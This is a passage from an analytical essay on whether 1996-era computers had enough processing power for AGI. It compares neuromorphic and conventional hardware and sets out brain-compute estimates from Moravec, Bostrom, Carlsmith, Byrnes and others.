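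Ordinary computers also displaced the Connection Machine, the best-known parallel computer of the 1980s. Thinking Machines built it with AI in mind and gave the first model 65,536 very simple processors. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, used one in Australia in the 1990s. He recalls in *Webmind's Digital Environment* (Goertzel and Goertzel) that it was very awkward to program and not much faster than a network of workstations or good PCs. Thinking Machines went bankrupt and afterwards sold software that made a network of ordinary workstations behave like a Connection Machine. The network wasted some of its power on communication between the computers, but it was still better value because workstations were mass-produced. Goertzel had once expected to need a biological computer for his own AI project, but he ended up planning it for PCs.

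The CAM-Brain Machine, which Brown used for his estimate in 1999, came out of the same frustration with slow computers. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) explains that de Garis had been evolving small neural networks on a Macintosh. His program tried random variations, kept the best and varied those again. Each network he added slowed the simulation, and after about a dozen it was too slow to use. The CAM-Brain Machine could evolve a network in about one second and was supposed to combine up to 64,000 of them into an artificial brain for a robot kitten. De Garis and Korkin estimated that 16 people would need two years to design all the networks.

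When this plan came out, the manufacturer had already stopped making the reprogrammable chips the machine depended on. The machine updated 130 billion very simple cells per second. If each update takes 100 ordinary operations, a single RTX 4090 has enough arithmetic speed for more than 800 billion updates per second.

Special machines lost to ordinary processors mainly because their market was small. A company that sells millions of processors can spend far more on improving them than a company that sells a few dozen machines. If ordinary processors double in speed every eighteen months, a special machine that starts out ten times as fast loses its lead in five years. Special machines can compete better now, because the speed of single processors stopped growing at that rate in the 2000s. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and Patel and Singh find that such chips beat graphics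 processors on large, stable workloads. But graphics processors still bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue, and they owe their start to the mass market for computer games.

### The hardware lottery

These defeats are weaker evidence against brain-like designs than they seem. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Good ideas can therefore look like failures for years. Researchers already had the main method for training neural networks in the 1980s, for example, but the networks came to dominate AI only after 2012, when people trained them on graphics processors.

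Goertzel and Goertzel similarly argue that engineers adopted the von Neumann architecture because it was easy to build and test, and that the billions of dollars they have since spent on improving it make any rival look worse by comparison. They suspect that AI based on logical rules would never have become so important if most computers had been parallel. Neuromorphic chip researchers have the same complaint. In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, Craig Vineyard says that conventional serial hardware makes neuromorphic programs less efficient. His colleague Aimone adds that researchers have had to think in terms of small programs because the hardware was new, and that he expects the advantages to appear at the scale of real brains.

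The hardware lottery is a good reason to keep funding unusual chips, but it doesn't show that AGI needs them. An idea that suits special hardware may still run acceptably on a PC, as neural networks did. The lottery could still matter a great deal for discovery, because researchers who have only conventional computers may never try the program that would work, even if their computers could run it. The argument also applies to 1996, when a neural network that failed on a PC might have worked on more suitable hardware.

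### Neuromorphic computers in 2025 and 2026

The largest neuromorphic systems are still far smaller than a human brain. Intel describes Hala Point, which is about the size of a microwave oven, as a research prototype with as many units as an owl's brain has nerve cells. In 2025 Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips and nearly twice as many units. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025) gives the number of its synapses. Cortical Labs, the company whose nerve cells played Pong, has since helped build a server rack with living human cells in Singapore, according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026).

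| System | Units or nerve cells | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey (2025) | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 watts |
| Rack of living cells (2026) | about 16 million | unknown | 800 to 1,000 watts |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion | about 20 watts |

Hala Point can process 380 trillion synapses per second, which is fast enough for a brain by Cannell's estimate of 100 trillion per second. But it holds far too few synapses. Storing 100 trillion would take about 780 Hala Points, which together could draw two megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $200 an hour, 100 times the cost of running Byrnes's inefficient computer, so a neuromorphic machine is not automatically cheap to run either.

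Intel reports that Hala Point does up to 15 trillion operations per second per watt, as good as or better than graphics processors. Its engineers measured this on a network pruned to a tenth of its connections and fed with random noise. The test measured the efficiency of the circuits, but the network wasn't doing anything useful.

Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey runs a language model, the "DeepSeek brain-inspired large model", that can reason, write and solve mathematical problems. Its announcement gives no size, speed or test score for the model. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, so the full version would not fit on the machine if each synapse held one weight.

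Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, give much more detail. They adapted a language model with 370 million weights, in which almost every weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a common factor. The chip can then add or subtract a signal where it would otherwise have to multiply. They put one block of the model on one chip and used preliminary measurements to estimate how the whole model would perform:

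| Hardware, running the same model | Writing, tokens per second | Energy per token written | Reading a 16,000-token text, tokens per second | Energy per token read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (estimated) | 41.5 | 0.4 joules | 6,632 | 3.7 millijoules |
| Nvidia H100 | about 13.5 | about 10 joules | 84,600 | 0.9 millijoules |

When generating text, the neuromorphic system, Loihi 2, is three times as fast as the H100 and uses about a twenty-fifth of the energy. But the H100 was serving a single user, which is close to the worst case for a graphics processor because it fetches every weight to produce just one token. When processing a long text, the H100 can reuse its weights, which makes it nearly 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 with a quarter of the energy use.

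The model is also weak. It scored an average of 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 33%. Qwen2, a conventional model with 500 million weights, scored 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues also compared Loihi 2 with a small graphics processor for portable devices. They estimated that their model on Loihi 2 would write almost three times as fast as ordinary models of similar size on the graphics processor and use about half the energy, which would be useful for a voice assistant.

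Work from 2026 promises larger gains, but most still need confirmation on neuromorphic chips. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a 370-million-weight model in which fewer units are active at a time. Using earlier measurements on 24 Loihi chips, the paper calculates that the model would write 5.4 times as fast as the dense version and be 5.4 times as energy-efficient. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) cites a spiking language model with about 1.5 billion weights that was nearly 20 times as energy-efficient as a graphics processor, but it ran on a reprogrammable chip rather than a neuromorphic one. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) presents a way to reduce the number of spikes a language model needs. The paper acknowledges that the model still predicts text noticeably worse than its conventional counterpart,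 and that an energy saving for a whole system can't be claimed until it is measured on physical neuromorphic hardware.

Living cells are further behind. The cells in the Singapore rack last about six months before they need replacing. IO+ notes that its makers have published no benchmarks that would allow a comparison with ordinary servers.

### The leading systems of 2026

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are much larger than these models. Patel and Singh cite reports that the biggest have around a trillion weights or more, over 2,000 times as many as the model on Loihi 2. They consider neuromorphic computing promising but not ready for this scale.

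The leading systems run on accelerators instead. Neither Hala Point nor Darwin Monkey could hold a trillion weights at one per synapse.

The success of these systems shows that conventional chips can support very general abilities, since people now use language models of the same basic design for conversation, programming and scientific research. Whether it also proves that an AGI can run on conventional hardware depends on how demanding the definition of AGI is.

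A critic could object that accelerators are already partly brain-like. They work in parallel, and some, such as those from Groq and Cerebras, keep a model's weights in memory on the chip. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) groups neuromorphic hardware with these accelerators because both combine memory and computation on the chip. If AGI turned out to need such chips, people who believe it needs brain-like hardware would have been right about one important feature.

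But most accelerators are graphics processors, which run at more than a billion clock ticks per second and exchange ordinary numbers, not spikes. The memory bottleneck is another reason to classify them as conventional. It exists because they must fetch weights from separate memory, whereas a synapse both stores its weight and applies it.

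## How 1996 computers compare with estimates of the brain's processing power

Even if conventional chips can run an AGI, the chips of 1996 may have been too slow. Nobody can measure how much computing power a program needs before it exists, so most people who have estimated it for AGI started from the human brain, which already has general intelligence. Some took a part of the nervous system whose job a program can already do, and scaled up the computing power that program needs to the whole brain. Others counted the signals that pass between nerve cells and assumed that each one is equivalent to a certain number of computer operations.

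### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million nerve cells and sends its results to the brain along a million fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second. Moravec wrote vision programs for robots, and he knew that such programs need about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The rest is multiplication:

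- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second for the retina
- 10^9 × 100,000 (the brain's size relative to the retina's) = 10^14 instructions per second for the brain

The factor of 100,000 is generous. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is at least 30,000 times as large. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small compared with the other uncertainties.

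Moravec checked his result against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer doing 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is hardly an independent check, because nobody has measured that fraction, and a third would have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed. Chess may also need far less computing than Moravec assumed. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a person.

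10^14 instructions per second, divided among 100 billion nerve cells, is 1,000 per cell. Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a nerve cell, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed spikes per second. His estimate is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand cells do together. In 1998, programmers knew how to write such a program for the retina, but not for the parts of the brain that plan or use language.

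### Counting signals

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 as his lower figure and calculated a higher one from the brain's connections. He multiplied 10^11 nerve cells by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher. He thought it might be much lower because large groups of cells often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, and a program would need to calculate that shared signal only once.

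The weakest number in this calculation is the 100 signals per second. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and concluded that 100 is much too high, mainly because of the energy that spikes use. He cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per cell in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's own estimate of the average was 0.16. Electrode recordings had probably made the average seem higher because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. With one signal per second, Bostrom's calculation would give 2.5 × 10^15, so the firing rate accounts for most of the gap between his two figures.

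Carlsmith assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each of these, giving a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. One FLOP is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by a fixed amount, which a program can model with one addition. The higher figure allows for more detailed models. For example, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to model how a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds.

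A program must also work out when each cell fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer cells than synapses, but the program may have to update every cell a thousand times per second, even when it is silent. A simple model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per cell per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspected this model was more detailed than a program would need. Learning might add a factor of about two, judging by the usual method of training neural networks.

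Overall, Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%. He also warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates, and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Byrnes revised Carlsmith's calculation downward. He considered 10^14 synapses a much better figure than 10^15, partly because many of the brain's cells have far fewer synapses than the main cells of the cortex. That gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. Byrnes allowed one FLOP for each and arrived at 10^14 FLOP/s, which he called a very conservative upper limit, since better programs might need less. This limit depends on the assumption of one FLOP per spike, and with Carlsmith's 100 it would be 10^16 FLOP/s.

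Byrnes has since revised his post twice. In June 2024 he corrected what it said about how much the brain stores, and in December 2025 he added the comparison with Super Nintendo emulators. He left the 10^14 figure unchanged both times.

Other estimates lie well outside this range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They gave an 80% chance that an AGI would need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times that much. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median forecast that an AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, according to Byrnes's 2023 post. That figure is for an actual program, so it is not strictly a brain estimate.

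One estimate made in 1996 was low enough that the best computer of that year could have met it. Carlsmith reports that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas multiplied 10^10 cells by 1,000 synapses and 10 spikes per second to get 10^14 bits per second. Freitas then divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers worked on 64 bits at a time, to get about one trillion FLOP/s. His synapse count was too low and his firing rate too high, but these errors roughly cancel. The main problem is the division by 64, because adding two 64-bit numbers is one addition, not 64. If 8 bits of precision are enough for a synapse, as Carlsmith guessed, a processor could fit at most eight additions into one operation, and the estimate would rise to about 10^13 FLOP/s.

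### The shortfall in 1996

ASCI Red did about 10^12 FLOP/s, so by Moravec's estimate of 10^14 it was too slow by a factor of 100. A home PC with a 200 MHz Pentium, one of the fastest on sale in 1996, had a peak of about 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s and was too slow by a factor of 500,000. For a more typical 133 MHz machine, the factor was about 750,000.

The table gives the shortfalls as rounded powers of ten, so a 6 means the computer was about a million times too slow. The dates are for hardware, not for an AGI.

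| Estimate | Operations per second | Home PC, 133 MHz | ASCI Red | When the author expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | about 10^12 | 4 | 0 | no date |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 6 | 2 | supercomputers by about 2008, cheap machines in the 2020s |
| Bostrom, lower figure | 10^14 | 6 | 2 | supercomputers between 2004 and 2008 |
| Bostrom, higher figure | 10^17 | 9 | 5 | supercomputers between 2015 and 2024 |
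| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 8 | 4 | $1,000 machines by around 2020 |
| Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | 5 to 9 | 1 to 5 | already available in 2020 |
| Byrnes | at most 10^14 | at most 6 | at most 2 | already on sale in January 2023 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | 12 to 13 | 8 to 9 | no date |

These figures flatter the home PC, because they use its peak speed, whereas ASCI Red's speed is a measured one.

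Combining enough machines to reach 10^14 operations per second would have been expensive or limited by slow connections. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* mentions a computer capable of 3 × 10^12 operations per second that the American government had ordered for $94 million. At that price, 10^14 would have cost about $3 billion. The essay also describes a plan to get 10^13 operations per second from 100,000 volunteers' computers over the Internet, which suggests that a million volunteers could have supplied 10^14. Bostrom thought such a network might be able to simulate a brain, since the work divides easily into parts. But the parts of a brain exchange signals constantly, and a home modem of 1996 carried only about 4,000 bytes per second.

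### When the hardware was due

Every author in the table who forecast a date chose one after 1996. Bostrom's earliest date was 2004, for the world's fastest supercomputer. He started from the December 1997 record of 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. That speed has to double about six times to reach 10^14, which takes six years if it doubles every twelve months and nine if it doubles every eighteen. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such a machine.

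Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within about a decade, but he didn't think anyone would use a rare $20 million machine to make one artificial person when millions of people were available to do the work inexpensively. He thought machines that perform like people would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

Bostrom and Moravec were right about how fast computers would become. Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which Carlsmith puts at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, passed Bostrom's higher figure within the years he had given. The RTX 4090 came close to Moravec's figure in 2022 and cost $1,600. Kurzweil was too optimistic, since the same card is about 120 times slower than his figure.

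For decades, the computers AI researchers used had been falling further behind the fastest ones. AI programs ran at about one million instructions per second from the 1960s until around 1990 because, according to Moravec, whom Bostrom quotes, research budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. Researchers had used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, but by the 1990s many worked on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. The home PC is therefore a better guide than ASCI Red to the computing power a typical AI researcher had in 1996.

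### Whether the retina is typical

Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume. If he had scaled by the number of nerve cells, which by his own figures is 1,000 times higher in the brain, his 10^9 instructions per second for the retina would have become 10^12 for the brain. ASCI Red reached that speed in 1996. The whole shortfall of a factor of 100 therefore depends on which measure of size is right.

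Volume is probably the better choice. The retina's cells are small and close together, while a typical cell in the cortex has long branches and thousands of synapses, which take up space and presumably do some of the computation. But nobody has shown that computation is proportional to volume either. Carlsmith mentions an earlier retina-based calculation from 1989, in which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle got a range of 10^12 to 10^14.

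There is also some doubt about what the retina does. Moravec's 100 instructions detect an edge or a movement about as well as a robot needs, but a program that reproduced all of the retina's output might need more. Simple models do quite well. Carlsmith cites a talk by the neuroscientist Markus Meister in which a model's predictions for a natural film had an 80% correlation with the cells' real responses. The cells' own responses to repeated showings of the same film had a correlation of only 85 to 90% with one another. Some newer models, to which Carlsmith gave little weight, are neural networks that use at least 10^7 FLOP/s for each cell they predict. At that rate, the retina's million output cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s, and the brain would need 10^18 by Moravec's scaling.

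Bostrom argued that the retina is, if anything, more efficient than the rest of the brain. Evolution has had a long time to optimise a basic task like detecting edges, so the cortex probably contains more redundancy, and a program could save more by removing it. If so, the estimate of 10^14 is too high. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the cortex does the same kind of work less efficiently. The cortex might instead do work that is harder to imitate.

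Estimates from other parts of the brain are close to Moravec's. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil describes software by the engineer Lloyd Watts that models more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. In speech recognition, Watts's models could pick out one speaker against background sounds. Kurzweil later used Watts's work to estimate 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. He also made an estimate from a simulation of 10,000 cells of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. The simulation took 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per cell. At that rate, 10^11 cells would take 10^15 calculations per second.

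This agreement is encouraging, but all three regions deal with the senses or movement, and researchers chose them because they knew roughly what the cells were doing. According to Carlsmith, nobody knows what task most other circuits perform, so nobody can tell whether a simple program does it adequately.

### What a signal is worth

Bostrom counted five operations per signal because he assumed that each signal contains five bits. But the number of bits in a signal doesn't determine how many operations are needed to process it. A computer can add a five-bit number in a single operation. With one operation per signal, Bostrom's product would be 5 × 10^16.

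Counting only the synapses that receive a spike makes a much larger difference. Many brain simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not it has received a spike. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 1,000 updates per second, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. If a synapse receives a spike once every ten seconds, 9,999 of every 10,000 updates are unnecessary. A program can skip them, but it then has to fetch scattered synapses from memory, which is the inefficiency Cannell had in mind when he objected to Byrnes's estimate.

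### Dendrites and glia

The simplest models treat a nerve cell as a point that adds up its inputs. In a real cell, the inputs arrive on dendrites, branches that can produce their own spikes. A branch may respond strongly only when several neighbouring synapses are active together, so a single real cell may compute what would take a small network of these model cells.

Modeling computation in a cell's branches need not add much. In Carlsmith's example, a point model of a cell with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and another 10 FLOP to calculate whether the sum is enough to make the cell fire, or 1,010 FLOP in all. If the cell has ten branches, and each adds up 100 inputs and makes a similar calculation before passing on its result, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Since the branches form a tree, there can't be more of these calculations than inputs, so the total can rise by at most a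 factor of about 11. But this limit applies only if the program also processes every input at every time step. If it processes spikes only when they arrive, and the branches still need constant updating, they could multiply the computation needed by 100 or 1,000.

The best evidence Carlsmith found for a high figure is a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained neural networks to predict the output of a very detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. A good prediction, accurate to the millisecond, took a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith calculated would need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate per neuron, the whole brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two billion times the speed of ASCI Red. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

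The experiment shows that a cell's behaviour can be complicated, but not that the complications are useful for thinking. Similarly, predicting a hurricane may require a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues also thought a smaller network might do the same job. As a direct test, they proposed teaching a living cell a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single cell could learn it, that would be strong evidence against the low estimates of the brain's processing power.

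Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as nerve cells. Biologists long thought that they mostly did maintenance, but some evidence suggests that they also process information. If so, simulating them may still take relatively little computation, because there are over a thousand times as many synapses as glia. For example, if each of 85 billion glial cells needed 100 FLOP ten times per second, they would add about 10^14 FLOP/s. That would double Byrnes's figure but make little difference to Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15. Chemical signals that spread slowly through the tissue should also take little computation, unless each update needs a great many operations.

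Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's processing power. By Landauer's principle, a computer must release a minimum amount of heat for each bit of information it erases. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this minimum gives roughly 10^22 erased bits per second. The brain almost certainly works far below that limit, since it spends much of its energy moving signals around. Carlsmith also cites an estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating the random behaviour of the brain's individual molecules, which would clearly include far more than thinking requires.

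None of these objections makes the home PC of 1996 look fast enough. Scaling by cell count reduces Moravec's estimate by a factor of 100, but the PC is still nearly 8,000 times too slow. The answer is less certain for ASCI Red, because the same change removes its shortfall completely, while the doubts about synapses and dendrites would mostly raise the estimate.

The worm *C. elegans* offers another, more basic reason to be cautious about these estimates. It has only 302 nerve cells, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions, and computing power was not the main obstacle. If researchers can't say which details matter in 302 cells, their figures for the human brain's 86 billion are educated guesses.

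### An AI that thinks slowly

All these shortfalls apply only if the machine has to keep up with a person, but some kinds of thinking don't have to be fast. In April 2000, members of a mailing list discussed a symposium whose speakers had suggested that the computers of the day lacked the storage and power for AI. One member, Mike Linksvayer, understood why storage mattered but asked why an intelligent program couldn't simply run slowly on slow hardware. Brown replied that it could in theory, given enough storage, but that a human-level AI running a million times slower than a person would be useless.

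Yudkowsky disagreed. Apart from what the program itself could do, he thought its makers would know they had solved the problem of intelligence. They could then persuade IBM or another funder to pay for more hardware, or save the program on a CD for the first nanocomputer, a hypothetical machine with molecule-sized parts.

How slow such a program would have been in 1996 follows from the brain estimates. The table shows how long each computer would take to do one hour of human thinking, assuming that the program fits in memory:

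| Brain estimate | ASCI Red | Home PC, 133 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 9 hours | 9 years |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 4 days | 88 years |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 39 days | 880 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 11 years | 88,000 years |

If matching the brain takes 10^14 FLOP/s, Yudkowsky is right about ASCI Red. Researchers could have given the program an exam that takes a person an hour and read the answers four days later. Roboticists already worked this way. Moravec describes vision programs that found objects in a cluttered scene. He estimated that the task needed 10 billion instructions per second, but the programs ran at 10 million and took about an hour. They were too slow to guide a working robot, but they showed that the method worked, and Moravec used them as evidence of how much computing the task required.

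Brown's argument is stronger in the case of the home PC. If an hour's exam takes 88 years, the program's makers will die before they find out whether they have solved the problem. They also couldn't correct its mistakes, since they would have to wait years to see the effect of each change. Yudkowsky's argument works only if they have some other way of knowing that the program is intelligent, such as a mathematical proof or a test on a faster machine.

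If the program's owners started in 1996 and replaced the PC every eighteen months with one twice as fast, the program would complete its first hour of thought after about nine years instead of 88. But the original PC would have done less than 2% of the work, and the machines bought from 2001 onwards nearly 90%.

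## The argument that better programs would have made 1990s computers sufficient

By most brain estimates, a home PC of 1996 was at least a hundred thousand times too slow to keep up with a person. People who think the computers of that time were fast enough anyway believe that a well-designed program could do the brain's intellectual work with far fewer operations. Their argument has four steps:

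1. A brain estimate is a ceiling. If a brain does its work with 10^14 operations per second, then that many are enough, but a smaller number might be enough too.
2. Evolution did not design the brain for science or engineering, so the brain probably does this work wastefully.
3. A programmer who understands a task can often get the same result with far fewer operations than it would take to imitate whatever does the task now.
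4. So a computer far slower than the brain estimate could run an AGI.

Estimating the slowdown is the difficult part. If the brain estimate is 10^14 FLOP/s, a better program has to cut the computation needed by a factor of 100 to run at human speed on ASCI Red, and by a factor of about 750,000 on the home PC.

Savings of that size do occur. A program that sorts a million names by comparing every name with every other makes 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts short lists and combines them into longer ones, makes about 20 million, or 25,000 times fewer. No method that compares names two at a time can improve on merge sort by that much again, because every such method provably needs at least 18 million comparisons for some lists. General intelligence may also require some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows how much.

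### McCarthy and Yudkowsky

McCarthy gave the earliest date. In the version of his article revised on 12 November 2007, he wrote that in his opinion the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them." That means about 1977, when the fastest computer was the Cray-1, with a peak of about 160 million FLOP/s. A home PC of 1996 had nearly the same peak speed, so if the Cray-1 was fast enough, the PC should have been too. But McCarthy did not say which computers he meant, and most computers of 1977 were far slower than a Cray-1.

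He gave no calculation, but another passage in the article suggests his reason. He wrote that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as people, its programmers don't understand the mental mechanisms that do the task efficiently. One of his examples was the board game Go, which computers still played very badly in 2007. People mentally divide a Go position into parts, analyse each one and then consider how they affect one another. People do this in chess too, but chess programs treat the position as a whole and compensate by doing thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times as much in the case of Deep Blue.

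McCarthy expected AI researchers to solve Go sooner or later, and in 2016 the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. But its makers trained neural networks instead of programming the mechanism McCarthy had described. Cannell notes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that a successor, AlphaZero, trained on 5,000 of Google's accelerators. Better methods and much more computing arrived together, so Go is poor evidence that understanding can replace computing. McCarthy's rule is also hard to test, because it counts every program that needs a lot of computing as a sign of ignorance, even if no more efficient method exists.

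In a written conversation in late 2021, Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, asked Yudkowsky how much more people could get out of existing hardware by improving only the algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could "probably" run a human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with worse fine motor control. Ngo explained that he meant human researchers working for about a decade. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if the limit of human ingenuity was running AGI on a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether people would take a hundred years or a thousand to get fairly close to that limit.

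A home computer from 1995 is almost exactly the machine in the second claim, but Yudkowsky's statement is much weaker than the claim, because a person can be unsurprised by something without expecting it. And if the program takes a century to write, then saying in 2006 that only the program was missing understates how much work remained.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes wrote that he knew of no written justification for either of Yudkowsky's statements. Yudkowsky had a reason not to publish one. Earlier in the conversation, he said that revealing a true theory of what AGI can do would be a disservice to the world, while an argument based on a false theory would be unsound. He may therefore have had good unpublished evidence, but nobody else can check it.

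Byrnes was not much interested in whether 1995 computers could run an AGI, because he thought the answer would not affect any decision. If an AGI can run on a 2023 gaming PC, governments will already find it nearly impossible to control who has one. His 75% estimate for the RTX 4090 lends very little support to the claim about 1996, because that card does arithmetic more than 600,000 times as fast as the 1996 home PC.

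### How wasteful the brain might be

Yudkowsky did give general reasons for distrusting estimates of AI's computing needs based on the brain. He told Ngo that people and computers use energy in such different ways that the power a person uses is no guide to the power an AI needs. He expected the same of computation, and thought that anyone who learned how an AGI works would stop using biology to estimate its requirements. Ngo was not convinced, since learning more about human evolution had moved him away from Yudkowsky's views on a related question. The energy comparison also doesn't support the claim that a small computer would be enough, because AI systems often use far more power than a brain.

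Yudkowsky made a more specific argument about serial speed, which Cannell quotes in order to criticise. Nerve cells are slow, so a brain can do only about 100 operations one after another in a second, although it does vast numbers in parallel, while a modern processor can do a billion one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by simulating each unit in turn, but a parallel machine can't speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. Yudkowsky concluded that a skilled designer could use this serial speed to build general intelligence with fewer operations in total.

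Cannell replied that serial processing wastes most of a modern chip. A large processor has almost 100 billion transistors, and executing one instruction at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. This is a good objection to serial programs on current hardware, but it hardly applies to a Pentium, which had about three million transistors and did little in parallel. The home PC of 1996 could do about a million times as many consecutive steps per second as a brain, but only about a millionth of the total work. Whether the extra speed compensates depends on how much of thinking is a long chain of steps. Checking a proof might be such a chain, but recognising a face almost certainly isn't.

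Byrnes took a position between two schools of thought. One expects AGI to become far more efficient than the brain because evolution barely selected people for tasks like programming. The other expects AGI to be less efficient for a long time because evolution filled the brain with finely adjusted machinery that programmers will struggle to copy. Byrnes mostly rejected the second view because he thought a small team could work out the necessary adjustments by trial and error.

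But he doubted that other designs for intelligence would be much better than the brain's. He guessed that leaving out abilities an AGI doesn't need, such as smell, would save about a factor of two. He expected a larger saving from different hardware. For example, he thought the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's nerve cells, exists mainly to compensate for slow nerve signals, a problem computers don't have. People also haven't done science long enough to evolve brains suited to it, which might allow a further saving of unknown size.

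The largest saving he quantified is a factor of 100, his guess for the gain from understanding the brain's methods. That would lower his ceiling of 10^14 FLOP/s to 10^12, about the speed of ASCI Red. The home PC would still be more than 7,000 times too slow. Byrnes's main doubt about his own estimate was that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses to save computation, and make up for it with larger computers.

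A reader of Cannell's post gave another argument that programs could need far less computation. Einstein contributed far more to science than an average person, although his brain presumably did no more operations per second. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates such differences, because the scientist who is slightly ahead gets most of the credit. He added that about 100 billion people have lived and none seems to have been ten times as able as von Neumann, so ability apparently levels off. Einstein's example suggests that the same amount of computation can produce very different results. But his brain was about the same size as other people's, so the example is not evidence that a program could do as well with a millionth of the computation.

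### Calculators and game consoles

Byrnes uses the example of a pocket calculator to show that simulating a device's transistors can take far more computation than doing its job directly. Suppose the calculator's chip has 5,000 transistors and takes 1,000 clock ticks to multiply two numbers, and a laptop needs ten operations to update one transistor for one tick. The simulation then takes 50 million operations, but the laptop can multiply the numbers directly in one. If understanding the brain allowed a similar reduction in computation, the home PC of 1996 would have been more than fast enough.

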